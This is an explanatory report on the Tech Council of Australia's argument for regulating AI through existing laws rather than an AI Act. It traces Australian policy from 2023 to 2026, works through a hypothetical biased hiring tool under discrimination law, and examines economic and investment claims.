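# The Tech Council of Australia's case for regulating AI through existing law

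## Who is the Tech Council, and what AI laws has Australia considered?

Australia has no single law for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 its politicians, companies and researchers have argued over whether Parliament should pass an AI Act for the whole economy, like the European Union's, or whether the country should govern AI through existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. The Tech Council of Australia, the main body representing the country's technology industry, favours using existing laws. It wants regulators to apply them to AI, the government to review them for gaps, and Parliament to amend them where a review finds a gap.

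### The Tech Council and its members

The Tech Council began in 2021 with 25 founding members. It grew out of StartupAUS, a group for start-ups, and set out to represent companies of every size. The Tech Council of Australia's *About Us* page lists founders including the Australian arms of Google and Microsoft, the Australian software firms Atlassian and Canva, and venture capital funds such as Blackbird and Square Peg. The Tech Council of Australia's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), submitted to a state parliamentary committee in October, put the council's membership at over 160 companies. Its website now gives the figure as over 150.

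The Tech Council of Australia admits multinationals with an active presence in Australia but tries to keep at least half its membership Australian, according to its *Our Members* page. Members can vote on its policy positions and sit on the subcommittees that contribute to its submissions. Companies that an AI law would regulate therefore help shape the Tech Council's submissions on it.

Atlassian co-founder Scott Farquhar chairs the board. In February 2026, members confirmed him as a director for another three years, according to IT Brief Australia's *Tech Council of Australia appoints new Chief Executive* (2026). Kate Cornick, who previously ran Victoria's start-up agency, became chief executive in May 2026, according to *Dr Kate Cornick*, a profile from CSIRO, the national science agency. Her predecessor, Damian Kassabgi, took over in June 2024 and led the organisation during most of the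 events below. He had been an executive at Afterpay, Google and Uber, and the first chief executive, Kate Pounder, later went to OpenAI, according to Startup Daily's *Lobby group the Tech Council of Australia’s Byron Bay-based CEO is stepping* (2025).

Tech Council members have a stake in the outcome because new duties would fall on them, whether the law regulated those who build AI or those who use it. Google and Microsoft sell general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can put to many uses, including some that the developer never planned. Other members build products with AI or use it inside their own businesses, and the venture capital funds own shares in companies that do.

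### The legal terms

A technology-neutral law applies to conduct regardless of the tool used. Under anti-discrimination law, for example, an employer may not reject a job applicant because she is a woman, whether a manager read her résumé or a program ranked it. The Tech Council also counts privacy, consumer, competition, copyright and workplace safety laws as technology-neutral, and considers company directors' duties under the Corporations Act relevant too.

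A sectoral law governs one industry or type of product, usually through its own regulator. For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medicines and medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors find disease in scans.

A gap analysis is a review of existing laws to find AI harms that they do not cover or cannot remedy. For example, a reviewer would ask whether an offence written with photographs in mind covers sharing a fake sexual image of a real person made with AI. The government amended the Criminal Code in August 2024 to make clear that the offences cover material created or altered by AI, according to its reply to the Senate (Australian Government, 2026).

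The last two terms, developer and deployer, determine who has a duty. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) defines a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. For example, a company that builds a résumé-ranking program is a developer, and a supermarket chain that uses it to rank job applications is a deployer. A deployer that adapts someone else's model is also a developer.

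### Towards binding duties, 2023–2024

On 1 June 2023 the industry department released a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. *Mind the Gap*, a briefing by the law firm Cornwalls, says the department asked 20 questions and wanted to identify gaps in existing governance, along with any further mechanisms that might support the development and adoption of AI. The paper drew 510 submissions. According to Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a later Senate committee report, industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act, a split that has held fairly well since.

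The government had not yet moved in either direction, although the Tech Council of Australia's own method was to start from gaps in existing law. In its New South Wales submission that October, the Tech Council supported regulatory safeguards and targeted reform where there were genuine gaps, but opposed an overarching AI Act and a new AI regulator. It also conceded that regulators had not made clear how existing laws applied to AI, and that Australia had no model for coordinating AI regulation.

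The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, went against the Tech Council's position. Ministers concluded that the existing legal framework did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, especially in high-risk uses and in frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models of the day. A major concern was that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harms before they occurred, when the speed and scale of AI could make some of those harms irreversible. Ministers therefore began to consider mandatory duties for the developers and deployers of high-risk AI, while promising to leave low-risk uses largely alone. They also promised a voluntary safety standard, work on labelling AI-generated material, and an expert advisory body.

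Meanwhile, the government continued its work on existing law, as the Tech Council had asked. In the 2024–25 budget it set aside A$4.2 million to clarify and strengthen laws that AI affects, with reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law.

The proposals paper, published on 5 September 2024, moved the government further from relying on existing law. Officials wrote that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. One of their examples was résumé screening. Some programs had discriminated against applicants of a particular ethnic group or gender, and applicants could see little of how the programs made decisions. The department proposed to judge whether a use was high-risk by the severity and extent of its possible effects on people's rights, health, safety or legal position, on groups, and on society. It also asked how the rules should apply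 to general-purpose AI.

For high-risk AI the department proposed ten mandatory guardrails. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, a briefing for members, lists them all. In condensed form, developers and deployers would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, including a strategy for complying with regulation;
2. run a risk management process;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of data;
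4. test models and systems, then monitor them in use;
5. make sure that people can oversee a system and intervene;
6. tell users when AI is making decisions, interacting with them or generating content;
7. give people a way to challenge a system's use or results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
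10. undergo conformity assessments, which certify that they comply.

On the same day, the government released a voluntary standard with ten guardrails, the first nine nearly identical to the mandatory ones. The tenth was for organisations to consult the people their systems affect, whereas the tenth mandatory guardrail required certification.

The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding. Under Option 1, Parliament would write them into existing regulatory frameworks, one domain at a time. Under Option 2, it would pass a framework law and amend existing statutes to fit. Under Option 3, it would pass an AI Act for the whole economy. Option 1 was closest to the Tech Council's approach because it would have kept existing statutes and regulators in place, but like the other two, it would have created new duties specific to AI.

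The Tech Council's first response was nonetheless friendly. It told members that it supported the release of the proposals for high-risk systems and welcomed the range of options. It favoured the options that drew on the expertise of established regulators. Its reservations were about detail, and it asked where the threshold for high risk would lie, whether companies would assess themselves against it, and how enforcement would work.

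In November 2024 a Senate committee on AI went further than the government had. The Human Rights Law Centre had told it that Australia needed a law modelled on the European Union's. The committee observed that arguments for adapting existing laws came particularly from the large technology companies that develop general-purpose models, but there was also support outside industry. SBS, a public broadcaster, thought a standalone statute unnecessary, and the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, favoured adapting existing laws first and then regulating whatever gaps remained.

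It rejected Option 1 on the ground that separate amendments would produce siloed and inconsistent regulation. It saw merit in both of the others and chose Option 3, acknowledging that an AI Act might duplicate existing rules. Its first three recommendations were:

- new, dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy;
- a definition of high risk that rests on principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of specific high-risk uses;
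- the inclusion of general-purpose AI models on that list.

The first recommendation was the AI Act that the Tech Council opposed. The council had supported the second recommendation's approach to definition. The third would have placed the models of some of the council's largest members under the strictest rules. A Senate committee can only make recommendations, and the government did not reply until April 2026.

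### Back to existing laws, 2025

Whether Australia needed an AI Act was an open question again by the time the government held its economic roundtable in August 2025. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork* that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, promised a gap analysis to find out whether existing legislation could meet the government's objectives or "whether it requires one overarching bill". The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended a similar order of work. Kassabgi argued that "we don't need an AI act" and that the government would do better to train regulators and departments in how current laws apply. Chalmers had not ruled out an Act, but he had moved towards the Tech Council's position by making one depend on existing law falling short.

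In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws and made existing regulators responsible for identifying and dealing with AI harms in their own fields. According to *Australia's AI Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, this meant that the mandatory guardrails would not go ahead, although the government did not explicitly rule out an AI Act. The government also provided A$29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the government said that the institute "will not be a regulator" and that established laws would remain the foundation of its approach.

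A change to the Privacy Act is an example of targeted amendment. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they have substantially automated, and what personal information is used in those decisions.

This convergence did not extend to copyright. The Tech Council had told the New South Wales committee that Australian copyright law was outdated by international norms. The government still declined to consider a text and data mining exception, which would let AI developers copy works for training without the owner's permission.

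### The turn of July 2026

Seven months after releasing the National AI Plan, the government partly changed course. On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a set of mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards. In his speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese said that the government had until then responded issue by issue and sector by sector, and that AI now needed a coordinated approach like those earlier governments had developed for civil aviation and genetics. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the speech a significant shift from the plan.

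Some parts of the speech took the government further from the Tech Council's position than others. The most detailed obligations concerned large data centres, which would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and limit their water use. Albanese also promised that the law would give artists and journalists control over the use of their work in AI training. But he said he did not want to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", and he did not propose a general AI Act of the kind the Senate committee had recommended. The Office of AI was a coordinating body, and the Tech Council had sought better coordination in 2023. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft backs Australian Government AI framework*, reported that Microsoft, a founding member of the Tech Council, supported a nationally coordinated framework.

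Five days later the government published *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues). It committed to a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build safety into their products and act on potential harms in advance. It also promised consultation on further privacy reform, work on AI safety in the workplace, a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, and an examination of consumer law for problems such as surveillance pricing, where a shop uses data about its customers to set prices. Most of this followed the existing-law approach, with each minister working on the law in their own portfolio. The duty of care went further because it would add a preventive obligation of the sort ministers had found missing in January 2024.

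The sharper break came in November, after Parliament had appointed a joint committee to examine AI and whether existing laws were adequate. Sugue (2026) reported in *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI* that the government would impose binding safety duties on frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them.

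## How does the Tech Council think existing laws can govern AI?

The planned regulator for frontier AI departs from advice that the Tech Council had given since 2023, when it first argued against both an AI Act and a single AI regulator. Its argument changed little over the next two years and rests on five claims:

1. Existing laws already apply to AI.
2. The risk of an AI system depends mainly on how people use it.
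3. AI resembles manufacturing, which Australia regulates without a single Act.
4. An AI Act would duplicate existing duties and confuse the businesses that must follow them.
5. A new regulator would gather expertise in one place when every regulator needs it.

In June 2023 the Tech Council of Australia called it a "common misconception" that AI in Australia was unregulated, since a range of existing laws already applied. Kassabgi made a similar point in August 2025, when he told Dudley-Nicholson that privacy intrusion, copyright breaches and defamation were already illegal. The government agrees that such laws apply, and *The legal landscape for AI in Australia*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists some of them for businesses. But a law that applies to AI can still be hard for an injured person to use.

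The Tech Council of Australia told the New South Wales committee that the risks of AI in a company's internal operations differ greatly from those of AI in policing or surgery. One company may also build a system for a good purpose that another uses irresponsibly. The Tech Council therefore wants regulators to concentrate on higher-risk uses, such as facial recognition, and avoid blanket bans, according to *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*, InnovationAus' report on the group's 2023 federal submission. This reasoning suits a résumé-ranking program better than a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list all its uses in advance.

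Whether an AI Act would duplicate existing duties depends on what Parliament put in it. Requiring developers to test medical software would repeat an existing duty, but requiring them to test hiring software would be new, because no Australian regulator approves hiring software before sale. Geoff Webb, a computer scientist at Monash University, objected to AI-specific law for a different reason. He told Dudley-Nicholson that if an AI system should not do something, no system should, and that a law for AI alone would lead lawyers to argue over what counts as AI.

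The Tech Council repeated its objection to a new regulator in its 2024 submission on the mandatory guardrails. *Time-Consuming and Costly* (Swan, 2024) quotes it as warning of "siloed expertise" across government and less incentive for other agencies to build their own skills. That is a real risk if a new regulator takes over work from existing ones, but the risk is smaller if it handles only work that no existing agency covers, as a frontier AI regulator might.

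### The comparison with manufacturing

The Tech Council compares AI in this century to manufacturing in the last, because both cover many techniques and contribute to products across the economy. Australia regulates manufactured products through several bodies and never passed a Manufacturing Act. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) covers medical products, food authorities cover food, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) covers general product safety.

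Manufacturers, however, face product safety rules that apply across the economy. Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) describes these rules. A federal minister can set a mandatory safety standard for a type of consumer good, covering its design, contents, tests and warnings. The minister can also order a recall if goods may injure someone, even when the danger is not imminent. People injured by a defective product can seek compensation from its manufacturer.

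Some products must also pass a check before anyone can buy them. Car makers must show that a model meets the Australian Design Rules before they can import it. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) cites these rules as a case where the government judged that technology-neutral law would not be enough.

The comparison is therefore a fair argument against putting every AI rule in one Act, but a weak one against special duties for dangerous kinds of AI, since such duties already apply to dangerous manufactured goods. Product safety law also fits AI imperfectly. Mandatory safety standards cover consumer goods and related services such as installation and repair, so the minister could not set one for a chatbot supplied purely as a service. As of Treasury's October 2025 report, no minister had ordered a recall over a risk of psychological injury, a common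 worry about chatbots.

### What the main laws cover

The Tech Council relies on several general areas of law and on laws for specific sectors, such as medical devices. The table covers the main ones other than intellectual property.

| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it | What is unclear for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How federal agencies and most larger businesses collect, use, share and protect personal information | The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | When a business may train a model on information that people gave it for another purpose |
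| Consumer protection | Misleading claims, unconscionable conduct, unfair contract terms, and faulty or unsafe products | The ACCC and state and territory agencies; consumers can also sue | Whether an AI product is a good or a service, and which company is its manufacturer |
| Anti-discrimination | Unfavourable treatment because of sex, race, age or disability, and unreasonable practices that disadvantage such groups | Mainly the affected person, who complains to the Australian Human Rights Commission and may then sue | How to prove why a system produced a result, and when its developer shares liability |
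| Work safety | Risks to workers' physical and mental health, including from software that monitors them or sets their pace | Federal, state and territory safety regulators | Whether duties on designers of work equipment extend to stand-alone software |
| Directors' duties | Directors who fail to take reasonable care in running a company, including its use of AI | The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, or the company itself | How well directors must understand the systems their company uses |
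| Medical devices | Software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease | The TGA | Which company counts as the manufacturer or the sponsor |

Directors owe their duties to the company, so these duties do little for outsiders harmed by its AI. The duties may still make boards ask questions before they approve a system.

Medical device software is the Tech Council's strongest example. A company must usually enter its product on a public register before selling it, and must hold evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) scrutinises products more closely if they could do more harm. The Tech Council cites Harrison.ai, a Sydney company whose software was used by about a third of Australian radiologists in 2023. Because a specialist regulator already has power over such products, an AI Act might add little.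 But whether the law applies depends on the maker's intended purpose, so it normally doesn't cover a general chatbot sold without medical claims, even if thousands of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

### A hiring tool that marks down women

Suppose a software company trains a résumé-ranking program on a supermarket chain's past hiring decisions, most of which favoured men. The program learns to lower the score of any résumé that mentions a women's sports team or several years away from work to raise children. The chain interviews only the highest-scoring applicants and rejects a well-qualified woman, though nobody at either company meant to exclude her.

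The chain is the deployer, and the Sex Discrimination Act 1984 forbids it to discriminate in hiring. Marking her down for the women's team could be direct discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment because of her sex. Marking her down for the career break looks more like indirect discrimination, in which an employer applies the same practice to everyone but it disadvantages women. The chain could defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination by proving that its practice was reasonable. It would not escape liability merely because it meant no harm or because another company wrote the program.

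She could instead use the Fair Work Act 2009, which forbids employers from refusing someone a job because of their sex. If she alleges this, the employer has to prove that sex was not one of its reasons. This helps applicants, but courts look at the actual reasons of the people who made the decision. A manager who trusted the ranking and didn't know it was biased could honestly deny having considered sex. The law is unsettled on how the test works when a program did the sorting.

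The Privacy Act covers the information in her résumé. The disclosure rule that starts on 10 December 2026 would probably apply to rejecting job applicants this way. The chain would then have to disclose in its privacy policy that it uses such programs, but the policy would not include her score or the reasons for it.

Her case against the developer is weaker, because the developer did not decide whether to hire her. The Sex Discrimination Act extends liability to anyone who causes, aids or permits unlawful discrimination, but that would be hard to establish if the developer did not know about the bias. The chain may have a better claim against the developer. If the developer advertised the program as free of bias, it may have broken the ban on misleading conduct even if it believed the claim was true. Consumer law also guarantees that products are fit for their purpose, and Treasury gives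 the example of a small business that recovers its losses from the supplier of a faulty chatbot. For software like this, the guarantee generally covers purchases below A$100,000, so a large chain would probably have to rely on its contract.

To get a remedy under the Sex Discrimination Act, the woman would have to:

1. Find some reason to suspect discrimination. She can ask the chain for the personal information it holds about her, although it may have grounds to withhold a score.
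2. Complain in writing to the Human Rights Commission, normally within two years. The commission charges nothing and can help the two sides settle, but it cannot rule on the case or award compensation.
3. Apply to a federal court within 60 days if the commission ends the complaint without a settlement. In some cases she first needs the court's permission.
4. Prove her case, probably with the program's records and an expert to interpret them. The court can order compensation. If she loses, she will not usually have to pay the chain's legal costs.

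The Tech Council is right that existing law prohibits what happened to her. But the bias shows up when many applications are compared, and she has seen only her own. The two companies could make that comparison before rejecting anyone, but none of these laws expressly requires them to test the program for bias first.

### The gaps that the Tech Council concedes

The Tech Council itself acknowledges some of these problems. In 2023 it conceded that guidance was unclear, coordination was poor, and the law did not settle who was responsible for an AI system when several companies were involved in building, supplying and using it. It wanted clearer duties for high-risk uses and clearer ways to explain how systems reach their results. It also described Australian privacy and copyright law as outdated, though on copyright it mainly wanted more freedom to train models.

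The Tech Council somewhat overstated the lack of coordination. DP-REG (2024), a forum of the competition, privacy, online safety and media regulators, reported that its members had worked together since 2022 to clarify how existing laws apply to generative AI. But the forum does not include the regulators for medicines, financial services or work safety.

The Tech Council proposes that regulators publish guidance, that Parliament amend laws with real gaps, and that Australia follow international technical standards. For example, Standards Australia has already adopted an international document on bias in AI systems, which the developer of the hiring program could use to test the program for bias. Such documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

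InnovationAus reported that the Tech Council wanted a new expert body to help regulators interpret existing laws and build their own knowledge of AI. Its members would have technical, legal, academic and industry backgrounds, and it could be temporary or permanent. The Tech Council pointed to Britain and New South Wales as possible models. New South Wales has a chief data scientist and a framework for checking government AI projects.

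The idea has some support from outside industry. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper* called for a legal gap analysis and an independent AI Commissioner to advise government and regulators. The institute, based at the University of Technology Sydney, later also supported mandatory guardrails. An advisory body on its own could explain to the Human Rights Commission how a hiring program works, but it could not require anyone to test it.

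### How to look for gaps in the law

The Productivity Commission has set out the most detailed method for deciding which laws to change. A reviewer starts with a particular use of AI and asks whether it raises the risk of serious harm compared with not using AI. For the hiring program, this means comparing it with human managers, who may be biased too. The reviewer then asks who can influence the risk and whether an existing law covers it, or could with better guidance or stricter enforcement. If that is not enough, the next options are to amend the law or write a new technology-neutral one, with an AI-specific law as the last resort.

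The Productivity Commission describes four kinds of gap. AI may create a new harm or make a rare one common, as with fake sexual images. A law may cover a harm when a person causes it, but it may be unclear whether the law still applies when AI does. AI may make an already illegal harm, such as fraud, much more frequent, in which case the commission would first try stronger enforcement or higher penalties. AI may also make it hard to establish who is liable. The hiring program mainly raises this last problem, on which the commission gives the least guidance. The commission lists questions for others to examine and says that a full answer is beyond its inquiry.

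The commission first proposed this approach in an interim report on 5 August 2025. Rountree, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, described it as a less interventionist vision of regulation. The report recommended completing the gap analyses and making AI-specific law a last resort. It also called for a pause on the mandatory guardrails (Piper Alderman, *Australia now has a National AI Plan*).

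Its final report, dated 10 December 2025, kept the first two recommendations but had no separate one for a pause. A pause would have had little effect because the National AI Plan had set the guardrails aside eight days earlier. The report named the guardrails and the European Union's AI Act as examples of laws to consider only as a last resort.

The commission thought the guardrails made sensible voluntary guidance but objected to making them mandatory. It said the proposal did not account for what existing laws could do, might treat common tools such as ChatGPT as high-risk, and regulated companies' processes without directly preventing harm. The Human Technology Institute had suggested working on the guardrails and a quick gap analysis at the same time. The commission replied that officials could not know how the guardrails would fit with other laws until the reviews were finished. It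 accepted that some risks might eventually need AI-specific law.

### What the completed reviews found

By December 2025 the Productivity Commission knew of three completed reviews, by the health department, the TGA and Treasury. It named no reviews of discrimination or work safety law. The TGA found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI but thought that terms such as "manufacturer" and "sponsor" might need amending. Many of its findings were that more review or consultation was needed. The commission still considered the TGA's review a good template for other agencies.

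Treasury's review of consumer law is the strongest official support for the Tech Council's argument. It found that the law's broad principles generally work well for AI, that the ACCC does not need new powers to deal with AI, and that Australian consumers have protections similar to or better than those in the European Union, Britain and Singapore. The comparison mainly covers consumer laws, and the AI Act also applies in the European Union.

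Treasury found that some of the law's wording fits software badly. Consumers have different rights for goods and services, and it can be hard to tell which category an AI product falls into. A court ruled in 2016 that software supplied online counts as goods, but that some of the data bundled with it may not. Treasury suggested amending the definition of goods to mention digital products, and the definition of a manufacturer to cover those who make them.

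It also suggested a technical change to the defence that protects manufacturers from liability for safety defects that did not exist when they supplied the product. That defence makes sense for a kettle, but the maker of a smart fridge can introduce a defect months later through a software update.

Treasury was less willing to change the rules on evidence. A consumer who wants a faulty product repaired or replaced only has to show that it failed. To win damages, she must prove that the fault caused her loss, and Treasury acknowledged that this could be difficult when an AI system's workings are complex or secret. A European proposal, since withdrawn, would have let courts presume the causal link in some cases. Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed such a rule, and said a detailed look at the burden of proof was outside the scope of its review.

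The review also left questions about discrimination and privacy to other laws. Treasury expected the government's wider programme on safe and responsible AI to look further at remedies under those laws. At the time, that programme included the mandatory guardrails, which the government set aside two months later.

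## Would AI-specific rules cost Australia investment and adoption?

The Tech Council also argues that new AI rules would add cost and confusion, so technology companies would invest elsewhere, other businesses would adopt AI more slowly, and Australia would miss out on growth. According to InnovationAus, the Tech Council warned in its 2023 federal submission that AI-specific rules "would risk driving capability and investment offshore" if the government also tightened laws such as copyright. It gave the New South Wales committee a similar warning about investment leaving the state. Both warnings were about the two changes together, not an AI Act alone.

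There is good evidence that regulation costs money. The evidence for the later steps is much thinner.

### How much growth is at stake

The Tech Council's best-known figure, from its 2023 report with Microsoft, *Australia's Generative AI opportunity*, is that generative AI could add A$45 billion to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. For the report, human reviewers and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, sorted tasks from an American database of the tasks in each occupation. On average, they judged that generative AI could automate 22% of working hours and assist with another 22%.

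They then put a value on those hours. They assumed that workers would spend about 93% of the automated hours on other tasks. For example, if a tenth of a worker's hours are automated and she reuses 90% of that time, she would produce about 9% more per hour. They assumed that work in assisted hours would be better, and valued the improvement at 20% of the hourly wage. They also added sales of new AI products, assuming that Australia would win about 2.3% of the world market for generative AI software, the same as its share of the world's billion-dollar start-ups.

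They placed generative AI at three different points on Australia's internet adoption curve to estimate how much of this potential businesses would use by 2030.

| Scenario | Year when the internet was at the same stage as generative AI in 2023 | Share of the potential used in 2030 | Value per year by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1987 | 13% | A$45 billion |
| Medium | 1990 | 21% | A$75 billion |
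| Fast | 1993 | 33% | A$115 billion |

The scenarios differ in how quickly Australia adopts generative AI, and none includes regulation as a variable. If new rules delayed adoption by three years, Australia would drop from the fast scenario to the medium one and lose A$40 billion in 2030. But Microsoft and the Tech Council did not estimate how long any rule would delay adoption. A delay would also postpone much of the gain rather than cancel it. They compared each scenario with an economy that had no generative AI, which supporters of an AI Act do not propose. They also wanted some regulation, including rules to promote transparency and accountability.

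The Tech Council confirmed to the New South Wales committee that the research had not been peer reviewed. Its assumption that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023 is already out of date. Even so, Microsoft's *New research identifies Australia's most promising opportunities in the new global AI economy* repeated the A$115 billion figure and included a supportive quote from Kassabgi.

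The Productivity Commission published a nearly identical number in 2025, estimating that AI could add A$116 billion to gross domestic product (GDP) over the next decade. It reviewed studies of multifactor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The studies predicted gains of 0.5% to 13% over ten years. The commission thought a gain above 2.3% was likely, and it converted 2.3% into A$116 billion in what it called a "back of the envelope" estimate. A gain of 0.5%, the lowest prediction, would be worth about A$26 billion.

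Neither figure measures the effect of regulation, and the two are not comparable. The Tech Council's A$115 billion is its best case for 2030 and counts only generative AI. The commission's A$116 billion counts all AI and is close to the least it thought likely by the mid-2030s. The Tech Council's figure is explicitly annual, and the other appears to be too. The commission's wording could suggest a ten-year total, but A$116 billion is about 4.3% of one year's GDP, which matches the rise in labour productivity it expected by the end of the decade.

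Newer estimates have the same limitation. The consultancy EY (2026) put the gain from greater adoption at A$95 billion to A$116 billion by 2036, with A$31 billion to A$38 billion in additional investment. Research funded by OpenAI estimated a gain of A$142 billion a year by 2030, including A$112 billion from adoption, according to Brandon How's *Tech and business groups rally behind $142b AI opportunity report*. The Tech Council's latest figure, A$249 billion for 2024–25, is the contribution of the whole technology sector, as reported in Capital Brief's *Tech sector contributed $249b to economy in FY25*.

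In the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, disputed how soon such gains would arrive. He cited studies finding that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for less than 5% of working hours, and that labour productivity rose by less than 1%. AI has improved a lot since then, though companies still need time to retrain people and reorganise work. Davis, Sacher and Santow argued in *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* that productivity projections should also count the costs of AI's risks. A rule that slowed adoption a little could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm.

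### Would companies invest elsewhere?

The Tech Council of Australia told the New South Wales committee that Australia invested too little in AI, citing the country's 0.3% share of global venture capital. That share is small for a country with about 1.5% of the world's GDP. But the figure covers venture capital of every kind. It also dates from 2017 to 2021, before the government had proposed the mandatory guardrails, so those proposals cannot explain it.

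Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers better evidence that regulation can reduce investment. The Productivity Commission cited research finding that, relative to the United States, venture investment in European technology fell by 24% after the law and European firms cut the data they stored by 26%. In one survey, companies with at least 5,000 employees spent over US$3 million on average to comply, and smaller firms bore a proportionally heavier burden. However, the GDPR is a technology-neutral privacy law, closer to the kind of law the Tech Council prefers than to an AI Act, so it shows that a demanding law can be expensive even if it was not written for AI.

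KPMG's *AI regulation and productivity* (2025) looked at regulation more broadly, comparing 25 developed economies from 1998 to 2023 using an index that scores restrictions on competition from 0 to 6. When a country's score rose by one point, its annual labour productivity growth was 1.76 percentage points lower on average. A one-point rise is large, since the median score was 1.58.

KPMG had too few years of data to test AI rules directly, so it used a measure of digital market rules as a substitute. A one-point rise in that measure was associated with a fall of 0.2 percentage points in labour productivity growth, and KPMG found no conclusive effect on multifactor productivity. The measure is only loosely related to AI rules, since it covers things like merger policy and fair trading on large platforms. KPMG still supported AI-specific rules for high-risk uses, but it opposed making the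 whole voluntary safety standard into law because the standard treats all AI tools and all sizes of business alike.

Recent investment in Australia shows no obvious sign of investors pulling out. EY's *The economic upside of AI for Australia* attributes a significant part of a 10.5% rise in business investment in the year to the March quarter of 2026 to data centres in New South Wales and Victoria. Amazon's plan to spend A$20 billion on Australian data centres was public by August 2025, when the mandatory guardrails were still under consideration. But data centre investment is a poor test of the Tech Council's claim, because the guardrails were aimed at AI systems and models rather than data centres. The figures also end before the government announced its new standards in July 2026 and its frontier AI duties in November.

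A company might not escape an AI law by moving overseas. If the law covers every AI product sold in Australia, a developer in Singapore has to comply too, unless it gives up its Australian customers. The Tech Council has said that Australian technology companies must sell abroad to grow and that many already measure themselves against global standards. An Australian law that matched foreign rules would cost these companies less than one that differed.

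### Would businesses adopt AI more slowly?

In February 2026 the Tech Council and Datacom, a technology services company, published a survey of 108 senior technology leaders. According to the Tech Council of Australia's *Tech leaders see 'real and immediate' opportunity in AI* (2026), 78% named AI as the defining trend of the year, but only 7% thought Australia had, to a "great extent", the capability and infrastructure to meet future demand for it. Datacom's managing director said capability, infrastructure and investment were holding back adoption at scale. None of the results in the announcement concerned regulation. The Tech Council called the survey a "directional snapshot", and it cannot represent businesses generally. Still, it offers little support for the idea that AI rules are the main obstacle.

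Not knowing what the rules will be can also discourage investment. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Dudley-Nicholson in August 2025 that several people in the industry blamed the government's "dithering" for holding them back. They feared investing in something that would later turn out to break the rules. Walsh's account is second-hand, and he himself wants protections like Europe's. But the Tech Council made a related point in 2023, when it said that uncertainty about how existing laws apply could hinder adoption.

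In *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, researchers at the e61 Institute, an economic research body, and the Human Technology Institute explain why uncertainty might matter so much (Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). To get much out of AI, a company may have to retrain staff, redesign its processes and buy new systems. It can't recover all of that money if the law changes, so it has a reason to wait. They cite research linking uncertainty about government policy to lower investment and employment, but they do not measure the effect of AI policy itself.

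Their conclusion partly favours the Tech Council. They prefer technology-neutral law and think that detailed AI-specific rules could date quickly and burden small firms most. They also criticise doing too little, because unaddressed harms may later lead governments to react with sudden and costly rules, and states may each pass their own. They argue that existing law can provide certainty only if regulators have enough money and give consistent guidance, and if Parliament is willing to write AI-specific rules where there is a strong case.

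Regulation might also help adoption by increasing public trust. Dudley-Nicholson reported on a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 people for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation. In it, 68% said they would be more likely to trust AI if clear laws governed it, and 59% wanted rules even if they limited AI's benefits. The Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2026), part of its campaign for safe AI, warned that without trust the public would "default to caution". But people do not always do what they say they will in surveys, and many use tools they don't fully trust. "Clear laws" could also mean existing laws that regulators explain and enforce better.

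### The copyright exception

The Tech Council wants existing copyright law loosened. It told the federal government in 2023 that Australia's copyright regime was "amongst the most stringent in the world" and unclear about AI. It argued that this could limit the training of models in Australia, deter investment, and leave Australian culture, language and values out of generative AI. At the time it asked for a closer review of the law, but its reasoning supports a text and data mining exception for AI training.

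The investment argument is stronger for copyright than for an AI Act. Australian copyright law generally applies only to copying done in Australia, so a developer can avoid its restrictions by training a model in another country. But little of the Tech Council's A$115 billion depends on training in Australia. Microsoft and the Tech Council expected Australian companies to build applications on other companies' models, because developing a model takes so much computing power and money. A copyright exception would matter more to data centres that hope to sell computing power for training.

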